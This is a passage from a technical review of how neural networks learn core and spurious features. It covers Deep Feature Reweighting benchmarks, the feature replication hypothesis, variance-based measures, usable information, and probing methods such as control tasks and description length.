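The main test of DFR as a repair used Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA, the label is blond or non-blond hair, and blond men make up 1% of the training images. In MultiNLI, each example is a pair of sentences, and the label is whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are more common in the contradictions. In CivilComments, the label is whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious features are mentions of groups such as women, Muslims or Black people. For the image datasets, the base network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and for the text datasets it was BERT, a language model pretrained on books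 and Wikipedia.

The table below shows worst-group accuracies. The first two columns of figures compare ordinary ERM with DFR. For the last two, Kirichenko and colleagues trained the extractor on data with the minority groups removed, then fitted the new output layer to a group-balanced subset of the training set.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | ERM without minority groups | The same extractor with a new output layer |
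|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 8.4% | 66.5% |

DFR nearly doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA and raised it by 18 points on Waterbirds. The gains on the two text datasets were smaller, at 8.8 and 14.5 points. On all four datasets, DFR either beat or came within about three points of group DRO, a method that uses group labels throughout training to give more weight to the group with the highest loss. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 points on MultiNLI and by 3.9 to 4.9 points on the others. Some drop is expected because these averages mostly reflect the majority groups, where the shortcut works.

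The last two columns are the more striking evidence for this view. On CivilComments, the extractor was trained only on toxic comments that mention one of the groups and non-toxic comments that don't. The network classified 8.4% of its worst group correctly with its original output layer and 66.5% with a new one, close to the 70.1% achieved with an extractor trained on every kind of comment. On CelebA, leaving out the blond men while training the extractor did no harm once the output layer was refitted. Minority examples seem to matter much more for the output layer than for the extractor, at least when the extractor starts from pretrained weights.

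The network's worst-group accuracy before DFR was also a poor guide to the quality of its representation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the Waterbirds network with eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR, but only from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards. The network that started at 24.1% ended at 88.0%.

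The benchmarks can't show how much of the remaining error comes from the extractor. A worst-group accuracy of 70.1% on CivilComments could mean that the representation is missing features, or that the worst group contains comments that are hard for any classifier to label correctly. A comparison with a network trained on uncorrelated data, like the one on ColorMNIST, would help to distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark results don't include one.

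### Background and texture in ImageNet classifiers

Kirichenko and colleagues also applied DFR to networks trained on ImageNet, where spurious correlations occur naturally. In an experiment on backgrounds, they used ordinary photographs to fit an output layer for nine broad classes on top of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. It classified only 86% of objects correctly against the background of a randomly chosen image but 92% against a black background, so the extractor had already learned features of the objects themselves.

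They then fitted the output layer to photographs with randomly swapped backgrounds. Changing the background left the prediction unchanged on 92.4% of test images, up from 87.5%. The network classified 11.2% of mixed images by the background instead of the object, down from 14.8%. Both changes support the view that the output layer is at fault, though the second is small.

The other experiment concerned shape and texture. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks tend to classify by texture when the two conflict, as in an image with the outline of one animal and the skin of another. *Shape bias*, the share of decisions on such images that follow the shape, is 21.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

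Kirichenko and colleagues refitted this network's output layer on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with the original textures replaced by style transfer. Shape bias rose by 12.6 points to 34.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylized images from the start, including its feature extractor, had a shape bias of 81.4%. Retraining only the output layer therefore produced about a fifth of the 60-point gain from full training.

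This only partly supports the view. The increase shows that the ordinary extractor supplies shape information that its original output layer underweighted. But the original texture no longer predicts the label in stylized images, so a new output layer fitted to them should have relied on shape far more than it did if the representation had encoded shape as well as the fully trained network's did. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also fell from 76.0% to 65.1%.

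The comparison also doesn't isolate missing shape information, because training the whole network on stylized images can reduce the texture information in the extractor, which would raise shape bias even if shape were no easier to decode. When the training data combined ordinary and stylized images, the difference between the two approaches almost disappeared, with a shape bias of 30.6% after retraining the output layer and 34.7% after training the whole network.

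Another network was trained on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary ones. Its shape bias was 20.5%, slightly lower than the standard network's, but it was more accurate on every test set and transferred better to another task. Kirichenko and colleagues infer from this that the network had good shape features but its output layer still favoured texture. This is plausible but not certain, because the second round of training could also have changed the feature extractor.

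### Classifier retraining in other problems

Researchers working on different problems had reached similar conclusions. The earliest of these results, from Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), concerns rare classes. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* used a subset of ImageNet in which the most common class has 1,280 training images and the rarest has five. Networks trained on such data do badly on the rare classes, and the usual remedy was to show them rare examples more often throughout training.

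Kang and colleagues instead trained the whole network without rebalancing the data, then froze the feature extractor and trained a new output layer with every class sampled equally often. With a ResNeXt-50, overall accuracy rose from 44.4% to 49.5%. Accuracy rose from 7.7% to 27.0% on classes with fewer than 20 images, but fell from 65.9% to 61.5% on classes with more than 100. Overall accuracy was 48.9% when they also retrained the last block of the extractor, and at most 48.8% when they retrained the whole network. Of the sampling schemes they tried in the first stage, ordinary sampling produced the best representations overall.

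They also traced part of the problem to the output weights directly. Each class *i* has its own weight vector *w*ᵢ, and the vectors of common classes were longer, which raises the scores of those classes. Kang and colleagues divided each vector by a power of its length,

*w*ᵢ / ‖*w*ᵢ‖^τ,

with τ between 0 and 1. This one adjustment, without any retraining, gave 49.4%, almost the same as a new output layer. The directions of the original weights were evidently adequate, and much of the error came from their lengths.

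A rare class differs from a minority group, though. In Waterbirds, sampling waterbirds and landbirds equally still leaves 95% of each on the matching background. When Kirichenko and colleagues applied this class-balanced retraining to Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 74.5%, no better than ERM. The output layer must be retrained on data in which the spurious correlation is weak or absent.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, studied networks with far more parameters than training examples. Sagawa and colleagues had proved that in some settings a sufficiently large linear model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group, while a smaller model does reasonably well. This suggested that large models might need a different kind of training. Menon and colleagues found that they could improve accuracy on the worst group after training,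 either by fitting a new output layer to the learned representation or by moving the threshold at which the score switches from one class to the other. In a two-class network, moving the threshold changes only the constant *b*, so in settings where this is enough, the extractor can't have been the main obstacle.

Menon and colleagues refitted the output layer on training data. Kirichenko and colleagues compared this with refitting on held-out data and found that held-out data gave higher worst-group accuracy, with 92.9% against 90.2% on Waterbirds and 88.3% against 80.7% on CelebA.

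Independently of DFR, which appeared the same year, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) asked in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* whether the extractor or the output layer limits *domain generalization*, where a network trains on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and must then classify images from a new one, such as sketches. The new domain may differ from the training domains in many ways, not only in a single correlation.

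They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 by ERM on the training domains and froze the feature extractor. They then fitted a linear output layer to data from all the domains, including the one held back for testing, but did not use the test images themselves. They call this "cheating" because a real user would not have data from the test domain. For comparison, they trained an entire network on all the domains.

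The new output layer improved on the best existing methods by about 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually did about as well as the network trained on everything, but fell about 5 points short on a few domains. If the extractor had lost what it needed for the new domain, this gap should have been large.

To control for pretraining, Rosenfeld and colleagues also fitted the same kind of output layer to an extractor that had ImageNet weights but no training on the domains. This model did not reliably perform well, so the useful features came at least partly from ERM on the training domains.

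They then asked whether one can find better output weights without the test domain's data. Their method, DARE, multiplies the frozen representations in each training domain *e* by Σₑ^(−1/2), where Σₑ is the domain's covariance matrix, so that the entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then fits one linear classifier to all the adjusted domains, requiring that the average representation of each domain give every class the same probability. For a new domain, it uses the average of the training domains' adjustments. On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, DARE was about 3 points more accurate than an ordinary linear classifier on the same features. On one domain of another dataset, it was 3.6 points less accurate. DARE's gains are much smaller than those from "cheating" with the test domain's data. The information may be in the representation,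 but it is hard to tell which weights will use it without examples from the new conditions.

### Relation to the suppression experiments

In their abstract and introduction, Kirichenko and colleagues present their findings as contrary to those of Hermann and Lampinen and of Shah and colleagues, but their detailed comparison is milder. There, they say that their results do not contradict those of Shah and colleagues, who tested Dominoes only at 100% correlation. They also accept that one can construct datasets, as Hermann and Lampinen did, on which training suppresses predictive features. They claim that "in many challenging practical scenarios" networks still learn the core feature well, even if they rely on the spurious one.

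The studies also used different baselines. Kirichenko and colleagues compared decodability with the accuracy of a network trained on the core feature alone, while Hermann and Lampinen compared it with decodability from an untrained network. A feature whose decodability falls from 99% to 95% during training counts as suppressed in Hermann and Lampinen's comparison, yet a new output layer could still use it very well. This difference in baselines could explain much of the apparent conflict over shapes and colours.

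The bit-string task is an exception. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude from Dominoes and ColorMNIST that a new classifier can decode the core feature accurately if the spurious correlation is below 100%, or if the gap in difficulty between the core and spurious features is smaller than the gap between recognizing a vehicle and recognizing a digit. In the bit-string task, probes could no longer decode the XOR even when the easy feature's correlation with the label was well below 100%. A correlation below 100% is therefore not always enough to preserve the harder feature. It must also matter how hard that feature is to compute and how many examples the network has to learn it from.

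## The view that harder features are present but outweighed by easier ones

A representation can contain two features but much more of one than the other. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) argued that such an imbalance could reconcile results that seemed to conflict. Shah and colleagues had found networks whose outputs ignored the harder feature, while Kirichenko and colleagues and Rosenfeld and colleagues had recovered useful features by fitting a new output layer.

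Addepalli and colleagues propose the *feature replication hypothesis*, which says that training stores many copies of the easier feature in the representation and only a few of the harder one. Because the easier feature has more copies, the output layer gives it more total weight, so the neglect of the harder feature seen in the output weights originates in the representation.

### Counting colour and shape units

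The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from a two-class version of Coloured MNIST, in which 1s appear on reddish backgrounds and 5s on greenish backgrounds. The digit's shape always matches the label, but colour is slightly less reliable because the two colour ranges overlap a little. The paper describes colour as weakly correlated with the label, but if the colours are spread evenly over each range, only about 3% of images fall in the overlap. A classifier using only colour would then be right about 98% of the time.

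Addepalli and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network with 32 units in its penultimate layer. They counted 26 colour units and 4 shape units, defined as units whose activation had a correlation above 0.9 with colour or shape respectively. The network classified 99.9% of images correctly when the colours followed the training pattern, but only 59.1% when the colours were random, where guessing gives 50%.

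The network still made some use of shape. On the randomly coloured images, its output had an average correlation of 0.61 with the shape units and 0.81 with the colour units. If the colours were evenly spread, its score of 99.9% is also slightly higher than colour alone could have achieved, which suggests that it used shape when the colour was ambiguous.

A count of units is a rough measure, though, because it depends on the cut-off and gives every counted unit equal weight. Four units with large activations could influence the output as much as 26 with small ones.

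### Why copies give the easier feature more weight

The second part of the argument relies on a known result about gradient descent. If a linear layer can separate the training examples, and training minimizes the logistic loss without a penalty, the direction of the weights approaches that of the *maximum-margin classifier*. This classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights of any linear classifier that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

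To study the effect of duplicated features, Addepalli and colleagues consider labels *y* = ±1 and two features that each predict the label perfectly. The easy feature is *y* + *n*₁ and the hard feature is *y* + *n*₂, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are independent noise between −0.5 and 0.5. The representation contains *d* copies of the easy feature and one of the hard feature, for a total of *d* + 1 entries.

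1. The noise can bring every entry as close to zero as 0.5*y*. For such an example to score at least 1, the weights must satisfy 0.5(*w*₁ + … + *w*_(*d*+1)) ≥ 1, so they must add up to at least 2.
2. Among weights that add up to 2, the sum of squares is smallest when they are all equal. Each weight is therefore 2/(*d* + 1). These weights also satisfy the condition for every other training example, because no entry is ever closer to zero.
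3. The *d* copies of the easy feature have a total weight of 2*d*/(*d* + 1), while the hard feature has 2/(*d* + 1). The easy feature's influence is *d* times as large.

With five copies, each weight is 1/3. Suppose that a new input has an easy value of −1 and a hard value of +1. Its score is

5 × (1/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × (+1) = −4/3,

so the classifier sides with the easy feature. Noise cannot rescue the hard feature here. Even if the easy value is only −0.5 and the hard value is as high as +1.5, the score is −1/3. The classifier gets every such input wrong if the label follows the hard feature, although that feature predicted every training label.

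A feature stored in *d* identical entries has the same influence on this classifier as one stored in a single entry that is √*d* times as large, and so has *d* times the variance. This is why the hard feature in the earlier two-entry example, which had a hundredth of the easy feature's variance, supplied only about a hundredth of the score.

### Equal weights only produce a tie

If the representation has one copy of each feature, the maximum-margin weights are (1, 1). An input with an easy value of −1 and a hard value of +1 then scores 0. With noise, the sign of the score is random, so the classifier is right on half of the inputs where the features disagree. Removing the extra copies therefore stops the classifier from always following the easy feature, but doesn't make it follow the hard one. Both features fit the training data perfectly, so there is no way to tell from the data which will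 stay reliable.

If the toy training set also contains examples whose label follows the hard feature while the easy feature points to the other label, the maximum-margin weights become 0 on every copy of the easy feature and 2 on the hard one, however many copies there are. In theory, then, copies can explain neglect of the hard feature only if both features predict the label equally well in the training data.

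Waterbirds is not tied in this sense, because 240 of its training images break the correlation. But a large network can memorize those images, as Sagawa and colleagues described. The output layer can then separate the training set while relying mostly on the background, so the toy result may still apply approximately.

### The feature reconstruction regularizer

Addepalli and colleagues designed a penalty to counteract the copies. Their *feature reconstruction regularizer* adds a second function *T* that tries to rebuild the whole representation from the class scores. If *W* stands for the output weights, the penalty is the size of the error,

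‖*e*(*x*) − *T*(*W* *e*(*x*))‖.

The experimenters freeze the extractor and train *W* and *T* together on the usual classification loss plus this penalty. If the scores depend only on colour, *T* can rebuild the colour units but not variation in shape. The penalty therefore favours output weights that preserve some information about both.

For the toy data, they show that minimizing this penalty makes the total weight on the easy copies equal to the weight on the hard feature. The proof uses the error on the worst-reconstructed entry, so five copies of a feature count no more than one. In their experiments they also tried summing the errors over all entries, which makes the five copies count five times.

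On Coloured MNIST, retraining only the output layer with the penalty raised accuracy on randomly coloured images from 59.1% to 64.9%. The output's average correlation with the colour units fell from 0.81 to 0.71, while its correlation with the shape units rose from 0.61 to 0.65. The theory suggests the gain should be modest. In the toy setting, if the features agree on half of the test inputs, an exact tie between them gives 75% accuracy, and the retrained network did not reach that. Unlike Deep Feature Reweighting, the method needs no group labels or balanced held-out data, but it cannot identify the core feature. If colour had been the reliable feature, the same penalty would still have moved weight from colour to shape.

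Addepalli and colleagues ran a harder test on the ten-class version of Dominoes, in which the digit and the photograph each determine the class in every training image. They gave each half of the image its own ResNet-18 extractor and joined the two sets of 512 activations. They then replaced the digit's activations with their average to measure how well a network could classify by the photograph. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

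| Training | Accuracy from the photograph |
|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary training | 51.9% |
| New output layer, ordinary training on the same data | 52.7% |
| New output layer, with the reconstruction penalty | 59.1% |
| New output layer, with digits that no longer predict the class | 65.1% |
| Penalty on the output layer, then on the extractors | 68.1% |
| Whole network, with digits that never predicted the class | 88.5% |

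The network scored 36.6 points lower after ordinary training than after training in which the digit was useless. A new output layer that could not rely on the digit recovered 13.2 of those points, so outweighing can explain at most that part of the loss. The other 23.4 points were not recovered, which means the network had learned the photograph less well during ordinary training.

The penalty can also improve the extractors. For the fifth row, Addepalli and colleagues froze the output layer they had trained with the penalty, then fine-tuned the extractors with that layer in place. When they fitted another output layer with uninformative digits, accuracy from the photograph was 77.4%, compared with 65.1% for the original extractors. On DomainBed, a benchmark of five datasets that tests networks on unfamiliar kinds of images, the penalty raised average accuracy from 63.3% to 65.7% when applied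 to the output layer alone, and to 66.8% with fine-tuning. Those gains show that the penalty is useful on more natural images, but not whether the networks had stored copies of easy features.

### How much variance each feature occupies

Variance gives a measure of imbalance that does not need a cut-off for individual units. In their 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues reversed the direction of a probe and used linear regression to predict the activations from the feature. After subtracting the average representation, they computed

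*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (total squared size of the activations)

on new inputs. A feature with an *R*² of 0.5 accounts for half of the variation in the representation.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to the two-output network described earlier, which had fully learned both its easy feature (one bit) and its hard feature (a parity). The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer, and the hard feature for around 5%. Most units responded to the easy feature. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one, which resembles the mixture of colour and shape units in Coloured MNIST.

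Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the parity first and added the easy feature later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had the larger share of the variance. A feature's frequency also affects how much variance it occupies. A feature present in 10% of the training examples occupied less than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

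Another part of the gap comes from how a network can compute a hard feature. The XOR of two bits can be computed as "either bit but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These routes need different intermediate results, and a regression on the final XOR value misses much of the variance due to them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured the variance explained by every combination of the bits that enter the hard feature. This alone did not close the gap, but it did when they had also trained the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature then had slightly more variance. The figure of 5% therefore understates how much of the representation is used to compute the parity.

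### Complexity and importance in an ImageNet classifier

These studies used small networks or chose the features in advance. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) instead extracted features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They approximated each image's representation as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary of 10,000, about five times the number of units. Each direction is a feature, and its weight in an image is the feature's value *z*.

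They measured a feature's complexity by how late in the network a linear decoder could recover it:

*K* = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ Var(*z*) *R*²ₗ,

where *R*²ₗ is the share of the variance in *z* that a linear decoder recovers from layer *l*, and the sum runs over *n* layers. The simple features included sky, grass and lines, while the complex ones included ears, whiskers and insect legs. Importance was the average absolute amount that a feature adds to a class score. Because the output layer is linear, this amount is the feature's value times its weight.

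Fel and colleagues found that important features were not especially simple after one pass through the training data, but that after 90 passes the complex features tended to be less important. They also tested redundancy by masking 10%, 50% or 90% of the units and measuring how much of each feature remained. Complex features lost more than simple ones, as the replication hypothesis predicts, although spreading one feature over many units is not quite the same as storing separate copies of it.

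Accuracy fell noticeably as Fel and colleagues removed more and more of the complex features, starting with the most complex. The network used these features, although each contributed only a little.

Some of the link between simplicity and importance may come from the measures themselves. If two features are equally decodable, the one with less variance gets a higher complexity score and also tends to add less to the class score, because its values are smaller. This can't easily explain the whole trend, since the same measures gave no such link early in training. A feature that appears in more images also gets a higher importance score, whatever its complexity. Fel and colleagues didn't sort the features into core and spurious, so their results can't show that the less important features would have generalized better.

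### Whether the imbalance causes the neglect

A network neglects a feature only if an easier feature can produce the same output. Low variance alone is not enough. In the two-output network, the parity occupied about 5% of the variance but fully determined its own output.

Lampinen and colleagues created such competition by freezing the representations of networks that had already learned both features. They then trained new classifiers on these representations to predict a single label, which agreed with each feature equally often. The classifiers relied on both features equally when the features were weak predictors, but relied much more on the easy one when both were highly predictive. Linear and nonlinear classifiers behaved similarly. Because the representations were frozen, the classifiers' reliance on the easy feature can't have caused the imbalance in them.

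Predictivity may matter because it affects how large a weight a faint feature needs. If each feature independently agrees with the label with probability *p*, the best logistic classifier gives both features a contribution of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), regardless of their scale. That is about 0.4 when *p* is 0.6 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.99. A faint feature needs a much larger weight to contribute 4.6, and training may end long before the weight grows that large.

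The ten-class Dominoes experiment supports the same conclusion. When Addepalli and colleagues discarded the output layer and trained another on the same data, accuracy from the photograph rose only from 51.9% to 52.7%. The new layer developed the same preference from the same representation and training set, so the original weights were not an accident of training the whole network at once. But the network had also learned the photograph less well in this experiment, so the result does not isolate the effect of copies or variance.

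When the whole network trains on one label, reliance on a feature may also make that feature more prominent in the representation. In a network with a single score, the gradient that reaches each entry of the representation is proportional to that entry's output weight. If the output layer starts to give larger weights to the entries that already carry colour, training changes the extractor most through those entries, which may strengthen them or produce more like them. Some of the 26 colour units could therefore be a result of the network's reliance on colour. A possible parallel is that the most important 1% of features in the ResNet-50 study became decodable at earlier layers as training went on. But reliance on a shortcut can't be the only source of imbalance, because a large gap also appeared in the two-output network, which had to use both features.

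Variance and preference do not match perfectly either. Shape accounted for the most variance in the ResNets that output several features of one object, yet Hermann and Lampinen's ResNet-50 favoured colour when the two competed. The networks and training tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. The training method can also change the imbalance. In bit-string networks fully trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one.

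## What a probe can show about whether a feature is present

The three views differ partly because researchers mean different things when they say a representation contains a feature. A feature is present *in principle* if some function of the activations recovers it, however complicated that function is. It is *usable* if a linear readout, such as the output layer, can recover it. Training has *added* it if a readout recovers it better than it would have without that training. The network *uses* the feature if the network's outputs depend on it.

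Kirichenko and colleagues mainly tested whether the core feature was usable. Hermann and Lampinen asked what training had added or removed, and Shah and colleagues asked whether the outputs depended on the feature. The answers can differ for the same network. In the 100% version of Dominoes with a seven or a nine in the bottom half, the outputs did not depend on the bottom digit, yet a new classifier could identify it from the network's representation with 99% accuracy.

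### Why a layer can make information usable but can't create it

An extractor computes the representation from the image alone, so the representation can't hold more information about the bird than the image does. Information theory states this as the *data processing inequality*. For any function *t*,

I(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*),

where the mutual information I(*X*; *Y*) is the average amount by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. By this measure no layer ever improves on the raw pixels, which makes it a poor measure of what a network has learned.

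Mutual information does not account for the computation needed to extract a feature. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt it. In practice, the topic is much easier to predict from the plain text.

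Their alternative, *usable information* or V-information, depends on a chosen family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Let *f*[*z*](*y*) be the probability that a predictor *f* gives to the true value *y* after seeing the representation *z*. Then

H_V(*Y* | *Z*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*z*](*y*) that any *f* in V achieves,

and H_V(*Y*) is the lowest average for predictors that see no representation. The usable information is the difference:

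I_V(*Z* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *Z*).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information.

The XOR of two random bits *a* and *b* shows how the two measures differ. The bits determine their XOR completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no linear classifier can do better than assigning each answer a probability of 0.5, so the linearly usable information is 0. If a layer adds the product *ab* as a third entry, a linear classifier can read the XOR perfectly, because it equals *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. The usable information then approaches 1 bit as the weights grow, although the layer has added no new information, since *ab* is computed from the two bits. The reverse happened in the bit-string task, where single input bits stayed readable but their XOR did not.

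*Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about text, which is easier to learn from as embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) than as raw word sequences. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to comparisons between representations, and notes that usable information has a direction, meaning that one representation can predict another better than the other predicts it. This helps explain how a parity could be perfectly decodable from a network's activations but account for only 5% of their variance.

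The 2026 paper also uses a conditional version, which measures what a representation reveals about *Y* beyond what another variable already does. For Waterbirds, that variable could be the background. In the training set, the uncertainty about the type of bird is 0.78 bits, and knowing the background removes 0.54 of them. A probe fitted and scored on images in these proportions could seem to find more than two thirds of the information about the type of bird in a representation that encodes only the background.

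### Baselines for a positive result

If a probe predicts a feature better than chance, the representation contains information about the feature that this kind of probe can use. Whether training made that information usable depends on how well the same probe does elsewhere, such as on an untrained copy of the network.

One baseline for a probe is the raw input. If a linear probe predicts a feature equally well from the pixels, the extractor has not made that feature more usable. Another baseline is an untrained network, which Hermann and Lampinen used for colours and shapes. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, made both comparisons for ELMo, a language model that represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its sentence. A probe for part of speech, such as noun or verb, reached 91.3% accuracy on ELMo's lowest layer, which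 represents each word without its context, and 97.8% on the next layer. When they replaced all the weights above the lowest layer with random ones, the probe still reached 95.7%, so training those weights added only about 2 points.

For networks that start from pretrained weights, a third baseline is the pretrained network before further training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) measured how much pretrained word embeddings contributed to networks trained on MultiNLI. In one network, a probe identified a sentence's tense with 82.5% accuracy when training started from pretrained embeddings and 61.4% when it started from random ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Without this comparison, one might have attributed the whole result to MultiNLI training.

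The fourth baseline is a network trained on the easy feature alone. For Dominoes, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on only the top digits, zeros and ones. They then fitted a new output layer on the network's features to classify the bottom half of held-out images that contained both halves. The table compares the results with those of networks trained on both halves at 100% correlation.

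| Bottom half | Extractor trained on the top digit only | Extractor trained on both halves |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or nine | 92.5% | about 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | similar to the control |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | similar to the control |

An extractor trained to tell zeros from ones was enough to tell coats from dresses 92% of the time, presumably because detectors for strokes and outlines help with both tasks. At 100% correlation, only the version with sevens and nines clearly beat the control, with an error rate of about 1% compared with 7.5%. Some of the apparent recovery of the core feature at 100% is therefore transfer from the easy feature. At 95% and 99%, the networks trained on both halves beat the control on all three versions, so transfer alone does not explain those results.

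The control shows only how high a probe can score when the extractor learned nothing from the bottom digit. It does not divide the 99% neatly into 92.5 points of transfer and 6.5 points of learning, because a network trained on both halves could have developed some of the same stroke detectors from the bottom digit.

### What a negative result leaves open

A failed probe shows that one kind of classifier, with particular settings and examples, did not find the feature. Xu and colleagues give a bound on how far a measurement of usable information can be from the true value. If log-probabilities lie between −*B* and *B*, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error from *N* examples is at most

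4*R* + 2*B*√(2 log(1/δ)/*N*),

where *R* measures how easily the family of probes can fit random noise. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*, so halving the bound takes about four times as many examples. A more flexible family has a larger *R* and overfits more easily. A family that is too simple may be unable to express the relation at all, and more examples can't fix that.

Hermann and Lampinen tuned their probes more thoroughly for images than for bit strings. They tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for images and kept the best, but used a single learning rate and no weight decay for bit strings. Their failure to decode the XOR is therefore slightly weaker evidence of absence than a similar failure on images would be. Fitting the same nonlinear probe to the raw 32 bits would help to interpret this failure. If the probe could decode the XOR from the raw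 bits but not from the representation, the network had made the XOR less usable. If it failed on both, the probe was too weak for the test.

A penalty that is too strong can also hide a feature. Take the L1-penalized regression from Deep Feature Reweighting, with 500 balanced images and a single entry that equals +*a* for waterbirds and −*a* for landbirds. At a weight of zero, raising the weight slightly lowers the classification loss by *C* × 500 × *a*/2 per unit, while the penalty rises by 1 per unit. The weight leaves zero only if

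250 *C* *a* > 1.

At *C* = 0.01, a full-scale feature (*a* = 1) gives 2.5, and the probe detects it. At a tenth of that scale, the result is 0.25, and the probe does not use the entry, even though it separates the birds perfectly. Rescaling the entries first or using a larger *C* would prevent this. Kirichenko and colleagues tried values of *C* from 0.1 to 1,000 in their Dominoes probes.

### Control tasks

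A flexible probe with plenty of data has the opposite problem, because it may learn to compute the feature itself from other information in the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. As a control task for a part-of-speech probe, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. The tags have no linguistic pattern, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

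| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it was far better at memorizing. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas dropout, the most common way to limit such probes, did not reliably help. But a linear probe is not always enough. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the one-hidden-layer probe reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the simplest probe. The most accurate probes on this task were nonlinear even after tuning for selectivity.

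Selectivity can also differ between networks on which probes are about equally accurate. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second contextual layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word embeddings, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied more on the identity of individual words in the untrained network.

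Later work questioned this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random tag makes the task trivial and unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe with 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests suggested otherwise. The paper considers whether the representation itself helps with the random task, in which case a high control score need not come from the probe. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting accuracy with the probe's complexity, since researchers can game either measure on its own.

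The same objection would apply to Waterbirds. A control task could give each bird species a random label, but if the representation separates the species, even a modest probe would learn those labels easily. Control tasks remain in use despite these objections. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, uses random tags and selectivity for a part-of-speech dataset.

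### Description length

Voita and Titov's method measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, a sender knows the representations and the labels, and a receiver knows only the representations. The *description length* is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, including the bits needed to describe the probe that predicts them.

Their *online code* includes this cost indirectly:

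1. Send the first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* classes.
2. Train a probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use it to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits.
4. Add the new block to the training data and repeat until no labels remain.

Suppose 1,000 images, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, are split into blocks ending at images 100, 500 and 1,000. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. If a probe trained on these gives every later label a probability of 0.99, the other 900 take about 13 bits, for a total of 113. If a probe on another representation gives each label a probability of only 0.6 until it has been trained on 500 images, and 0.99 after that, the total is about 402 bits. Both probes end with the same accuracy, but the feature is harder to find in the second representation.

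Voita and Titov also used a *variational code*, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. On ELMo's lowest layer, the variational description length was shorter for real parts of speech (163 kilobits) than for random tags (267 kilobits), even though the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%, against 93.7%). In eight of the ten probe settings they tried, accuracy misleadingly suggested that random tags were better represented than real ones, but description length never did.

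Description length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. For labelling phrases by type, a probe reached 86.4% accuracy on ELMo's first contextual layer and 77.6% on the version with random upper weights, while the online code needed 570 kilobits for the trained layer and 1,081 for the random one. One exception was a test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the variational code was slightly longer for the trained second layer (56.8 kilobits) than for the random one (54.3), although the online code was shorter for the trained layer.

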